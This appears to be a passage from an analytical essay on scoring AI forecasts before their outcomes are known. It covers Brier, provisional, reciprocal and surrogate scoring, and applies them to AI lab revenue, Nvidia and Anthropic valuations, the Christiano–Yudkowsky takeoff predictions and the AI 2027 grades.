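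This makes it unlikely that prices come from investors like B, who gives an abrupt takeoff a 50% chance and expects to have little use for money afterwards. If B expected that takeoff within ten years, the ten-year real rate should be about 5 points higher than without AI. But the investors paying these prices could be people who give a takeoff a small chance and fear it would make them poorer, or people who expect only another very profitable technology industry.

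## Scoring a prediction before its outcome is known

Many predictions about AI concern 2030 or later, so nobody will know for years whether they were right. In the meantime, people often cite share prices as evidence that a forecaster is doing well or badly. The weight this evidence deserves depends on what the forecaster predicted.

### Predictions about output, prices and beliefs

"AI firms will earn $1 trillion in 2030" is a prediction about output, meaning what AI produces or what AI firms earn over some period. AI 2027's forecasts of chip production are also predictions about output. We can settle such predictions only by measuring the actual earnings or chip production, and a share price is indirect evidence of either.

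"An AI firm will be worth $6 trillion by the end of 2026" is a prediction about a price, so it can be checked against the market. On 6 October 2026 Bloomberg reported that Nvidia was close to that value. From their price on 2 December, its shares would have had to rise by 64% before the end of the year to reach it. Even a prediction about a price needs precise wording. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Is Now Second To Apple In The World's Most Valued Companies* put Nvidia's value at over $4 trillion at midday on 23 November, but Sputnik's *Nvidia Market Cap Adds Almost $1Trln After Huang's Return* (2026) gives $3.985 trillion at the close. Whether a prediction of $4 trillion for that day was right therefore depends on the time at which it is checked.

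"Investors will see it coming" is a prediction about beliefs. Prices are only partial evidence of those beliefs, because investors with very different expectations can produce the same price. A forecaster could instead predict a price, for example that long-term real interest rates will pass 5% at least a year before AI firms earn $1 trillion. That would be easy to check, but if rates stayed low, investors might still have seen the change coming, since economists disagree about whether good news about AI raises rates at all.

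A forecaster can easily be right about output but wrong about prices. In December 2025, for example, someone could have correctly predicted that Nvidia's revenue would double within a year but wrongly concluded that its shares would rise.

### The Brier score

Forecasters usually give probabilities, and the most common way to score these is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared gap between the forecast f and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

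Brier score = (f − o)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Some authors, including Himmelstein (2021), add up the squared gaps between forecast and result for every possible outcome, which doubles the score on a yes-or-no question.

The gap is squared because this rewards honesty. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a simpler rule that doesn't, in which forecasters earn as many points as the probability they gave to whatever happened. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely would earn 0.68 points on average by saying so, but 0.80 by claiming to be certain. Under the Brier score, the same person expects a penalty of 0.16 for saying 80% and 0.20 for claiming certainty. A scoring rule is called proper if stating your true belief gives the best expected score. According to *Proper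 scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), such rules began as a way to judge weather forecasts, and economists also use them to find out what people believe.

### A provisional score from a market probability

Suppose one forecaster gives a claim about 2030 a probability of 70% and another gives it 20%. Their Brier scores won't exist until the outcome does. But if a market puts the probability at q, we can calculate the score each of them should expect if the market is right. A forecast f will score (f − 1)² with probability q and f² with probability 1 − q, so the average is

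q(f − 1)² + (1 − q)f² = f² − 2qf + q = (f − q)² + q(1 − q)

The provisional score is (f − q)² + q(1 − q), where f is the forecaster's probability and q is the market's. The first term is the squared gap between the two. The second term is the penalty that even a forecaster who agreed exactly with the market should expect, because the outcome is uncertain, and it is the same for everyone. Once the outcome is certain, q is 1 or 0, the second term is zero, and the provisional score becomes the ordinary Brier score.

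| Situation | Score of the 70% forecast | Score of the 20% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Market at 50% | 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29 | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 |
| Market at 30% | 0.16 + 0.21 = 0.37 | 0.01 + 0.21 = 0.22 |
| Claim turns out true | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| Claim turns out false | 0.49 | 0.04 |

When the market falls from 50% to 30%, the ranking of the two forecasters flips, even though AI firms have produced nothing and lost nothing and neither forecaster has changed their mind. The flip happens at 45%, halfway between the two forecasts. A headline that the optimist "was right after all" would mean only that the market had risen back above 45%.

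### What a provisional score measures

The provisional score measures agreement with the market. It is lowest, and therefore best, when the forecast f equals the market's probability q, so anyone can get the best score by copying the market. A forecaster who is right when the market is wrong will score badly until the market moves toward their forecast.

A panel of forecasters, though not a market, has already underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast long-term risks and nearer events such as AI test results. Some were experts in the subjects, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the superforecasters gave probabilities of only 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the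 results that AI models later achieved on three benchmarks. The experts gave 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%.

Suppose someone had given the first of these results an 80% chance. Scored against the superforecasters' 9.3%, its provisional score would have been 0.58, while a forecast of 10% would have scored 0.08. The final scores would have been 0.04 for the 80% forecast and 0.81 for the 10% forecast. The superforecasters weren't bad forecasters in general. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that they and the experts did about equally well over 38 questions. So a panel with a good overall record may still be an unfair standard for questions about AI.

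In *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (2017), Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues scored forecasts by their squared gap to a stand-in for the outcome, which ranks forecasters in the same way as the provisional score. They proved that this score is proper, meaning that forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe, only if the stand-in is unbiased. An unbiased stand-in can be wrong on any given occasion, as long as its average equals the true probability. If the true probability is 60% and the market is equally likely to be at 40% or 80%, a forecaster still does best on average by saying 60%. If the market is equally likely to be at 40% or 60%, a forecaster who knows this does best by saying 50% instead of the true 60%.

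One test of the idea used forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament about world politics. The stand-in for the unknown outcome was the average forecast, pushed away from 50% so that 70% became 84%. The average was adjusted because each forecaster may know only part of the evidence. Suppose a coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, both equally likely beforehand, and two people each see a different toss come up heads. Each should give the next toss a 68% chance of heads, but someone who had seen both tosses would give it 76%. If the two had watched the same toss, 68% would be right, so the adjustment helps only to the extent that forecasters know different things.

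With 30 questions, scoring against the stand-in identified the better of two forecasters an estimated 73% of the time, compared with 82% for scoring against real outcomes. With four questions or fewer, the stand-in did slightly better, presumably because luck has a large effect on scores based on so few real outcomes. This is encouraging, but the questions all closed within about ten months. Witkowski and colleagues give whether people will reach Mars by 2030 as an example of a question that needs such a method, but they didn't test the method on questions that far ahead.

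### Why a share price doesn't give a probability

A share price is a probability-weighted average over possible outcomes, so turning it into a probability requires knowing what the firm would be worth in each one. Nobody can look up those values. Suppose a firm will be worth $5 trillion if the claim about 2030 is true and $1 trillion if it is false, both in today's money. If its market value is $2 trillion and q is the probability that the claim is true, then 5q + 1 × (1 − q) = 2, so q is 25%. If the firm would instead be worth $9 trillion when the claim is true, the same market value gives a q of 12.5%.

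Investors also weight outcomes by how much they would need the money in each one. If they value a dollar at half as much when the claim is true, the $2 trillion price in the first example corresponds to a probability of 67%. If they value it at twice as much, the same price corresponds to 11%. Using the prices of options on the shares avoids having to guess the firm's value in each case, but the same weighting affects those prices too.

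A firm's market value also reflects only the gains that go to its owners. Suppose investors realize that competition will give users more of AI's benefits, so the firm will be worth $3 trillion instead of $5 trillion if the claim is true. If they still give the claim a 25% chance, the firm's market value falls from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. Anyone still using the $5 trillion figure will conclude that the probability has halved to 12.5%. A forecaster who predicted large benefits from AI would then lose points only because investors expect more of those benefits to go to users.

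Nvidia's recovery in November shows how large the errors can be. Suppose the company is worth $6 trillion today if its revenue will pass $1 trillion in 2030, and $2 trillion if it won't. By Sputnik's figures, Nvidia's market value rose from $3.031 trillion on Friday 20 November to $3.985 trillion on Monday, so q rose from 26% to 50%. The forecaster at 20% had a much better score on Friday, but the forecaster at 70% had the better score on Monday. The main news in between, Jensen Huang's return, had little to do with sales in 2030.

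### Reciprocal scoring

If there is no good market probability, you can score a forecast against other people's forecasts instead. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed dividing forecasters with strong records into two teams that can't communicate, and paying each person according to how closely they predict the other team's median forecast. If you expect the other team to try to be accurate, your best prediction of their median is your own best forecast of the outcome.

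The teams could also agree on a bad answer. Karger and colleagues imagine an organizer who asks three people how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and gives them a prize if their answers match. All three could say 500 million after careful modelling, but they could also all say zero and save themselves the work. In either case, none of them gains by changing their answer alone. In Karger and colleagues' model, the group avoids this problem if everyone knows that one member always does the work, because the others then have to predict that person's answer.

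Forecasters might also leave out something they know because they doubt the other team knows it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share information internally. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But larger teams don't help a forecaster who has a better argument that the other team has heard and rejected.

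In their first study, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for 30 June 2021, such as the oil price and the temperature in New York. The researchers offered one group prizes for the best Brier scores and another group prizes for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, while a third group had no incentive to be accurate. On the main measure of accuracy, the first two groups did about equally well, and both did better than the third. On a second measure, which used the whole range of each forecast, the group rewarded for matching the panel did slightly worse than the group rewarded for Brier scores.

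*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that this study was closer to a test of Witkowski and colleagues' method. Participants predicted the answers of a fixed panel, whose superforecasters were competing for prizes based on real outcomes. No two participants had to guess each other's answers, so the study didn't test whether two teams would settle on a lazy answer.

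The second study used two teams of about a dozen accomplished forecasters each. In the summer of 2020 they estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year, with and without 13 different policies. The teams' estimates of how many lives each policy would save had a rank correlation of 0.83, which is strong agreement. But both teams' forecasts of deaths were about a quarter too low, with a median of 280,000 when the reported number was just under 379,000. In a survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though usually close to it.

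Karger and colleagues consider the method "uniquely suited" to long-run trends, including technological development. The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament used it for questions that nobody could settle in time to pay a prize (*The Extinction Tournament*). But it seems unlikely to settle a dispute about takeoff. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists in that tournament were more worried about AI than superforecasters were, and that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. A forecaster's score would therefore depend heavily on which side the organizers chose for the panel. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, also recommend the method for long-range questions, but their more modest claim, that it would be worthwhile even if the gains in knowledge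 were small and limited to the next one to five years, seems easier to defend.

### Surrogate scoring

*Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2023) also scores forecasters against each other, but it estimates how often the other forecasters are wrong and corrects for it. For each question, the method randomly turns another forecaster's prediction into a yes or no, so that a forecast of 70% becomes a yes 70% of the time. This answer is the surrogate for the unknown outcome.

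Suppose the surrogate is wrong 20% of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no. A forecast of 70% should score 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The corrected score is

- (0.8 × 0.09 − 0.2 × 0.49) / 0.6 = −0.04 when the surrogate is yes
- (0.8 × 0.49 − 0.2 × 0.09) / 0.6 = 0.62 when the surrogate is no

The 0.6 is 1 minus both error rates. Neither corrected score is a sensible Brier score by itself. But if the event happens, the surrogate is yes 80% of the time, and the average corrected score is 0.8 × (−0.043) + 0.2 × 0.623 = 0.09, which is the correct score, so the surrogate's errors cancel out over many questions.

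The organizers can work out the error rates from how often forecasters agree. Suppose the true answer is yes for 70% of the questions and each surrogate is right 80% of the time. A surrogate will then be yes on 62% of the questions, and two surrogates will both be yes on 46%. If the surrogates were unrelated to the truth, both would be yes on only 38%, so the extra agreement shows that they contain information. A third surrogate for each question gives the organizers enough equations to solve for the error rates. They also have to know whether most of the true answers are yes or no, because otherwise they couldn't tell honest forecasters from people who all reported the opposite of what they believed.

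Liu and colleagues tested the method on 14 sets of forecasts and quizzes whose answers were known. The surrogate scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the true scores in nine of them, though they were about 20% too low. Of the forecasters the method placed in the top tenth, about 40% belonged there according to the Brier score, compared with the 10% expected by chance. The correlations were weaker when each question had only four or five forecasts.

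Surrogate scoring needs many similar but independent questions, and forecasters whose errors are unrelated once the truth is taken into account. Predicting whether each of several hundred published studies will replicate comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes using surrogate scores on such predictions, and warns that without the real answers it can't claim much about whether it has found the best experts.

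Long-range questions about AI don't meet these conditions. Revenue in 2035, chip sales in 2035 and the number of jobs AI replaces by then all depend on how capable AI becomes, so they are closer to one question than to three. Forecasters also read the same news and share the same misconceptions. If most of them underestimate AI for the same reason, the method will score them as accurate because they agree. The method could be more useful for a hundred questions about what particular AI models will achieve next year, but those forecasts can soon be checked against the real outcomes anyway.

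### A procedure for keeping score

None of these methods can replace the outcome, but a provisional score can still be useful to someone who keeps careful records.

The first step is to state the prediction as a flow, meaning an amount over a period, with a date. An example is "Anthropic will report revenue of at least $500 billion for the calendar year 2030," which would require about seven times its present annualized revenue. "AI will be worth trillions" is too vague to score. The prediction should also specify whether the figure is adjusted for inflation and how it will be scored if another company buys Anthropic first.

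The scorer then chooses the market reading and the dates on which to record it, such as the closing price on the first trading day of each month. Anyone who picks the date afterwards can make an optimist look good by choosing 6 October 2026, or a pessimist by choosing 20 November. If the reading is a share price, the scorer also writes down the assumptions that turn it into a probability and keeps them fixed. If they later turn out to be poor, the scorer adds a second series based on better ones and leaves the original unchanged.

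Keep provisional and final scores in separate columns. This table uses invented readings for the two forecasters at 70% and 20%.

| Date | Market reading | Provisional score, 70% forecast | Provisional score, 20% forecast | Final scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 50% | 0.29 | 0.34 | |
| February 2027 | 30% | 0.37 | 0.22 | |
| March 2027 | 40% | 0.33 | 0.28 | |
| Three-month average | 40% | 0.33 | 0.28 | |
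| Early 2031 | | | | 0.09 and 0.64 if true, 0.49 and 0.04 if false |

By 2031 each forecaster would have about 48 provisional scores and one final score. If these were all added together, a forecaster could rank highly for agreeing for four years with a market that turned out to be wrong. The provisional scores should use the original forecast, even if the forecaster later changes it, because otherwise a forecaster could score well by copying the market every month.

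It's better to base any comparison on an average over several months. Averaging the market readings gives the same result as averaging the scores, because the provisional score f² − 2qf + q is linear in q. Both methods give 0.33 and 0.28 in the table. Averaging greatly reduces the effect of a weekend like Nvidia's in November, but it doesn't correct a lasting error. If investors underestimate AI for three years, the three-year average will be wrong too.

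The last step is to state in advance what price would count against the claim, because otherwise it is too easy to treat a high price as confirmation and dismiss a low one as a temporary panic. The forecaster at 70% might choose an average market value for Anthropic below $1 trillion in the second half of 2028. Suppose they think this has a 20% chance of happening if the revenue claim is true and a 60% chance if it is false. If it happens, they should lower their forecast to 0.7 × 0.2 / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6), or about 44%.

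## Scoring the predictions made about AI takeoff

Two of the most cited predictions about takeoff come from Paul Christiano, who argued that it would be gradual, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects it to be abrupt. Both predictions are about world output. Neither Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds* nor Yudkowsky's response to it forecasts any firm's market value, so share prices can't show directly which of them is right.

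### What Christiano and Yudkowsky predicted

In February 2018 Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. World output now grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in 23 years. Doubling it in four years takes growth of 19% a year. If Christiano is right, people will live through several years of growth far faster than today's before output doubles in a single year. He later put the chance of a one-year doubling with no four-year doubling before it at about 30%.

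Christiano calls this a slow takeoff, although it would be fast by other definitions. AI Impacts notes that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* defines a slow takeoff as lasting decades or centuries and a moderate one as lasting months or years.

The essay comes closest to a prediction about AI firms when it discusses training costs. Christiano argues that if a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, someone could have raised half as much six months earlier. That would have paid for an AI that merely transformed the world, and its owner would have made "6 months of absurd profits". He doesn't say how large the profits would be. He also predicts that by the time incredibly powerful AI arrives, strange things will already be happening and most people will probably be alarmed.

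Yudkowsky responded to the essay on 14 September 2021, in the discussion that became Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds", and he was very confident that no four-year doubling would come first. In that response, he mentioned market value only to ask which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has 10% of Amazon's market value. He meant that having most of the ideas behind a success doesn't bring most of the success.

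### Why Yudkowsky's view allows almost any revenue beforehand

Christiano's argument assumes that an AI slightly worse than a world-changing one would have slightly smaller effects. Yudkowsky denies this, and one of his examples is a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, a thousand neutrons dwindle to almost nothing after 10,000 rounds, but at 1.001 they grow to about 22 million. Yudkowsky expects AI that improves itself to cross a similar threshold. He also points to chimpanzees, whose brains have most of what human brains have, but who have made no partial progress toward reaching the Moon.

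An AI below the threshold may still be useful, but on this view its earnings depend mostly on regulation and on how quickly people adopt it. Yudkowsky thought that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would change little, because design was no longer what delayed vaccines. A superhuman translation system might sell well, since few rules restrict it. He imagined a company making a lot of money from one for six months, and said this wouldn't matter because everyone would still die.

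He gave much the same answer to a hypothetical case in which AI persuades voters to open their borders and allow more housing, and world output doubles in four years. That growth would refute his prediction about growth but would not change his belief that AI will kill everyone. AI lab revenue of a few hundred billion dollars contradicts neither the prediction nor the belief.

This frustrates Christiano. He thinks the views of people who expect an abrupt takeoff are consistent with anything that happens until right at the end, while gradualists' views require AI revenue to keep growing. He therefore thinks growing revenue should count in favor of gradualism, and that the other side hasn't acknowledged this.

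### Christiano's update on AI revenue

In 2023 Christiano asked how high the yearly revenue of large, general-purpose deep learning systems would get before growth became explosive. Gradualists expect tens of trillions of dollars. He guessed that the figure under the discontinuity view could be anywhere from $10 million, if ten people in a basement made the breakthrough, to $10 trillion.

That range covers six tenfold steps. If the probability is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each step gets one sixth of it. Since $10 trillion is 10¹³ dollars, the chance that revenue passes x dollars before an abrupt takeoff is (13 − log₁₀ x)/6. Gradualists are supposed to be certain that it will. The likelihood ratio, which tells us how far to update towards gradualism, is therefore

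1 ÷ [(13 − log₁₀ x)/6] = 6/(13 − log₁₀ x)

At $1 billion, revenue has passed two of the six steps. The discontinuity view gave this a probability of 4/6, so the ratio is 3/2. At $100 billion, the probability is 2/6 and the ratio is 3.

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI together have annualized revenue of about $130 billion, so the ratio is 6/(13 − 11.11), or about 3.2. The conflicting reports about OpenAI's revenue make little difference, because a combined total of $120 billion gives 3.1 and $140 billion gives 3.2.

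| Yearly AI revenue | Likelihood ratio | Belief in gradualism, starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion (Christiano's guess for 2023) | 1.5 | 60% | 27% |
| $29 billion (OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2025) | 2.4 | 70% | 37% |
| $130 billion (the same two, late 2026) | 3.2 | 76% | 44% |
| $1 trillion | 6 | 86% | 60% |

Each ratio in the table includes the ones above it, so someone who updated by a factor of 1.5 in 2023 should now update by a further factor of about 2.1.

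Christiano also predicted in 2023 that this revenue would reach $10 billion within two or three years, if not sooner, and it did. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put OpenAI's annualized revenue alone at $13 billion in August 2025. They think OpenAI and Anthropic are growing about as fast as any company of their size ever has, or faster.

Christiano accepts the objection that, by this method, revenue can only count against an abrupt takeoff. Suppose Alice thinks the world will end in exactly ten years, and Bob thinks it will end at some random time before then. Alice's theory gives five uneventful years a 100% chance and Bob's gives them only 50%, so if they pass, they count against Bob, and only an early end could have favored him.

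### Putting Nvidia's market value into the formula

People who cite valuations as proof of AI's impact are in effect using market value where Christiano used revenue. The Nvidia entry in the table is an example.

| Date | Nvidia's market value | "Likelihood ratio" | Latest reported quarterly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October 2026 | $5.8 trillion | 25 | $96.2 billion |
| 20 November 2026 | $3.03 trillion | 12 | $115.8 billion |
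| 2 December 2026 | $3.66 trillion | 14 | $115.8 billion |

The apparent evidence for gradualism halved in about six weeks, although Nvidia reported higher sales during that time. Much of what moved the shares then, such as the chief executive's resignation, had little to do with AI's prospects. The formula is also very sensitive to market value near the top of its range. At $9 trillion the ratio would be about 130, and at $10 trillion it would be infinite, so under this formula a stock market rally could have ruled out abrupt takeoff.

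The mistake is to put a market valuation, which is a stock of dollars, into a formula that takes dollars per year. The profits that investors expect will count if and when AI firms earn them.

Some of Nvidia's figures are more suitable. Christiano suggested that spending on AI might be a better measure than revenue, because revenue depends on incidental details such as whether a company buys a service or provides it for itself. Nvidia's data-centre sales, at $430 billion a year, are a large part of that spending and give a ratio of 4.4. That is probably too high, because much of the spending is a bet on later demand.

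A share price can still be evidence, but we have to ask how likely that price was on each view. Suppose gradualists in 2023 would have given a 60% chance that some chip designer would be worth more than $3 trillion in late 2026, and people who expected an abrupt takeoff would have given it 40%. Such a valuation would then favor gradualism by a ratio of 1.5. The ratio could easily be closer to 1, because investors can be enthusiastic about AI in either case.

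### How much depends on the assumptions

Another AI safety researcher rejected Christiano's starting point. He expects a fast takeoff, but said that this belief doesn't predict the revenue of language models, just as conservation of energy doesn't predict the half-life of tritium. To forecast that revenue, he would look at what the models can do and how large the markets are. He thought Christiano had no right to assign him a forecast spread evenly from $10 million to $10 trillion.

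Christiano answered that a claim about takeoff speed has to imply something about earlier systems. If those systems transform the world first, the takeoff is gradual, whatever happens later. The other researcher suggested that the earlier systems might become about as important as the internet and then stop improving much. Christiano asked him where he expected that plateau, and why $1 trillion a year should be possible but not $10 trillion.

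This seems right to me as far as it goes, but it doesn't justify an even spread.

 

| Range assumed for the discontinuity view | Likelihood ratio at $130 billion |
|---|---|
| $10 million to $1 trillion | 5.6 |
| $10 million to $10 trillion (Christiano) | 3.2 |
| $10 million to $100 trillion | 2.4 |
| $1 billion to $10 trillion | 2.1 |
| $1 trillion to $10 trillion | 1 |

Christiano offered the upper limit of $100 trillion as a more generous version. The lower limit of $1 billion comes from the other researcher's best argument. Translation is a $60 billion industry, and tourists were already using poor machine translation in the 1990s, so hardly anyone should have expected AI revenue to stop below $1 billion. If so, passing that level provided no evidence. For the last row, no evidence is available yet.

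The formula also assumes that gradualists were certain revenue would get this far. On Christiano's spread, the chance of this was 31% under the discontinuity view. If gradualists would have put the chance at only 80%, perhaps because AI might have stalled for decades, the ratio falls from 3.2 to 2.5. If they would have put it at 50%, the ratio is 1.6.

Revenue may also repeat evidence that people have already used. The other researcher agreed that anyone surprised by what language models can do should change their mind, but doubted that the revenue figure then adds much. Christiano thinks it does, because it indicates how general the models are. But he was unsure whether "large, general-purpose deep learning systems" is the right category. If superhuman AI turns out to need a different kind of system, today's revenue is much weaker evidence about how that system will arrive.

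A ratio of about 2 to 3 seems reasonable for someone who had no firm view of where revenue would stop. That is a modest update, too small to settle the dispute for anyone who started out fairly confident.

### When revenue grows too fast for a gradual takeoff

Very fast revenue growth raises Christiano's ratio, but if it continued for long enough, his prediction about world output would fail. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers a world in which AI can do everything people do, so total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces as much as people do, because the total then grows from 2 to 4 times human output in a year. Four years earlier, AI produced 1/81 as much as people, so the total has almost doubled since then. Ordinary growth in human output makes up the small shortfall, and Christiano's prediction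 just about holds.

Now suppose AI output grows twelvefold a year, as Anthropic's revenue did. The first one-year doubling of world output begins when AI produces only a tenth as much as people, because the total then goes from 1.1 to 2.2 times human output. Even if human output grew at an ordinary 3% a year, world output would have risen by only about a quarter in the four years before, so this is a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition.

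AI labs' revenue is still only about a thousandth of world output, and its growth will probably slow long before revenue reaches a tenth. But rapid revenue growth is not the same as a gradual takeoff.

### How the AI 2027 authors graded their scenario

*AI 2027*, the scenario published in April 2025, predicted both the revenue and the valuation of a fictional leading laboratory. *Introducing AI 2027* suggests reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed. The authors therefore expected reality to be somewhat slower, so a grade below 100% doesn't mean that their forecasts were bad.

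The AI Futures Project published its first grades for the AI 2027 scenario in February 2026, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. A grade of 100% means that reality is moving as fast as the scenario, and 50% means half as fast.

| Quantity | AI 2027 | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) | About 116% |
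| Date at which a laboratory is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) | 44% |
| Average of the two | | | 80% |

One of the authors later gave the 44% and 80% figures, which together imply the 116%. The valuation grade is low because OpenAI, worth $300 billion when the scenario came out, took about six months to reach $500 billion, while the fictional laboratory took between two and three months.

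The authors put progress across all kinds of prediction at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Averaging the 15 individual predictions would have given 75%, but seven of those were about computing power, and they didn't want that subject to dominate. The choice affects their forecasts, since at 65% the takeoff that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

A few months later, one author thought valuations were about on trend, since the scenario had the leading laboratory worth $1 trillion in April 2026. The author relied on private trading in OpenAI and Anthropic shares, which valued each company at slightly over $1 trillion. A reader who trusted only official figures pointed to OpenAI's last funding round, which valued it at $852 billion, so the grade depended on which kind of valuation one accepted.

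In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its overall estimate to between 70% and 90%, and began using revenue to forecast when AI will be able to take over programming at the leading laboratories. An author had suggested this in the discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in an index of AI capabilities, and the project extrapolated from this. It gave more weight to estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers, because it is clearer how large that speedup would be when AI can take over programming than how high revenue would be. The project also notes that the revenue method leaves out changes in profit margins and in how much computing power a laboratory devotes to its customers.

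### Whether to average revenue and valuation

There is a case for grading both, since the scenario predicted both and the authors consider them decent indicators of the value AI provides. Leaving out the valuation after it had fallen behind would also have looked like an excuse.

But revenue was ahead of the scenario and the valuation was far behind, so the average of 80% describes neither. The valuation grade also depends on when OpenAI happened to sell shares. If investors would have paid the same price in August, the company reached $500 billion earlier than the grade assumes. Because investors base valuations partly on revenue, revenue and valuation aren't independent evidence.

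The problem is worse now that a leading laboratory has a daily share price. In the scenario, the leading company has annualized revenue of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion in 2026. The table compares Anthropic with these figures, using its fully diluted value. The percentages are simple ratios, which are easier to follow than the authors' measure of pace.

| Date | Revenue as a share of $55 billion | Valuation as a share of $2.5 trillion | Average |
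|---|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2026 (lowest trade) | 124% | 53% | 88% |
| 3 December 2026 (close) | 124% | 88% | 106% |

Anthropic went from behind the scenario to ahead of it in eight days without reporting any new revenue. It would be better to publish the two grades separately and use only the revenue grade to measure what AI has already done.

Share prices and forecasters' beliefs can also move in opposite directions. On 10 November 2026, five days after a sharp fall in AI shares, the AI Futures Project published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano also now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AIs could take control within 6 to 12 months.

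### The best case for each side

Gradualists can claim credit for a risky prediction that came true. They expected imperfect AI systems to earn a lot of money well before superhuman AI arrived, and the two leading laboratories now take in over $100 billion a year. Yudkowsky had stressed that regulation and slow adoption would hold early systems back, but writing software turned out to be a large market with few such barriers. He can fit this revenue into his view, but his view would fit any level of revenue, so it deserves less credit for the growth than the gradualist view, which required it.

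People who expect an abrupt takeoff can reply that both views still fit almost everything that has happened. World output is growing at its usual rate, as Yudkowsky predicted, and $130 billion is far below the tens of trillions that gradualists expect. If AIs took control within a year and world output doubled in the year after that, no four-year doubling would have come first, and Christiano's 2018 prediction would have failed however much money the laboratories had made by then.

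The last table lists the main predictions. "Provisional" means that later events could still decide the matter.

| Who and when | Prediction | Kind | Reading in late 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2018 | World output doubles in four years before it doubles in one | Output | Neither has happened | Provisional |
| Christiano, 2018 | Most people are probably alarmed before incredibly powerful AI arrives | Belief | Voters have decided 41 ballot measures on slowing data-centre construction | Provisional, and vague |
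| Yudkowsky, 2021 | World output stays on trend until an abrupt end | Output | On trend | Provisional |
| Yudkowsky, 2021 | AI may earn almost any amount before the end | Output | About $130 billion a year | Untestable, since no amount would contradict it |
| Christiano, 2023 | AI revenue reaches $10 billion a year within two or three years | Output | OpenAI alone passed this by August 2025 | Settled, correct |
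| Christiano, 2023 | AI revenue reaches tens of trillions a year before explosive growth | Output | About $130 billion | Provisional |
| Todd, 2024 | AI software earns at least $500 billion a year before 2028 | Output | About $130 billion from two laboratories | Provisional |
| AI 2027, 2025 | Leading laboratory at $18 billion annualized by the end of 2025 | Output | About $20 billion | Settled, slightly too low |
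| AI 2027, 2025 | A laboratory is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | Price | Reached in October 2025 | Settled, about four months too early |
| AI 2027, 2025 | Leading laboratory at $55 billion annualized in 2026 | Output | $68 billion (Anthropic) | Settled, reached |
| AI 2027, 2025 | Leading laboratory worth $2.5 trillion in 2026 | Price | $2.2 trillion fully diluted on 3 December | Provisional until the end of the year |
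| AI 2027, 2025 | AI becomes much more prominent in the public's mind | Belief | No increase in the survey the authors chose, as of August | Provisional, the authors' largest error so far |
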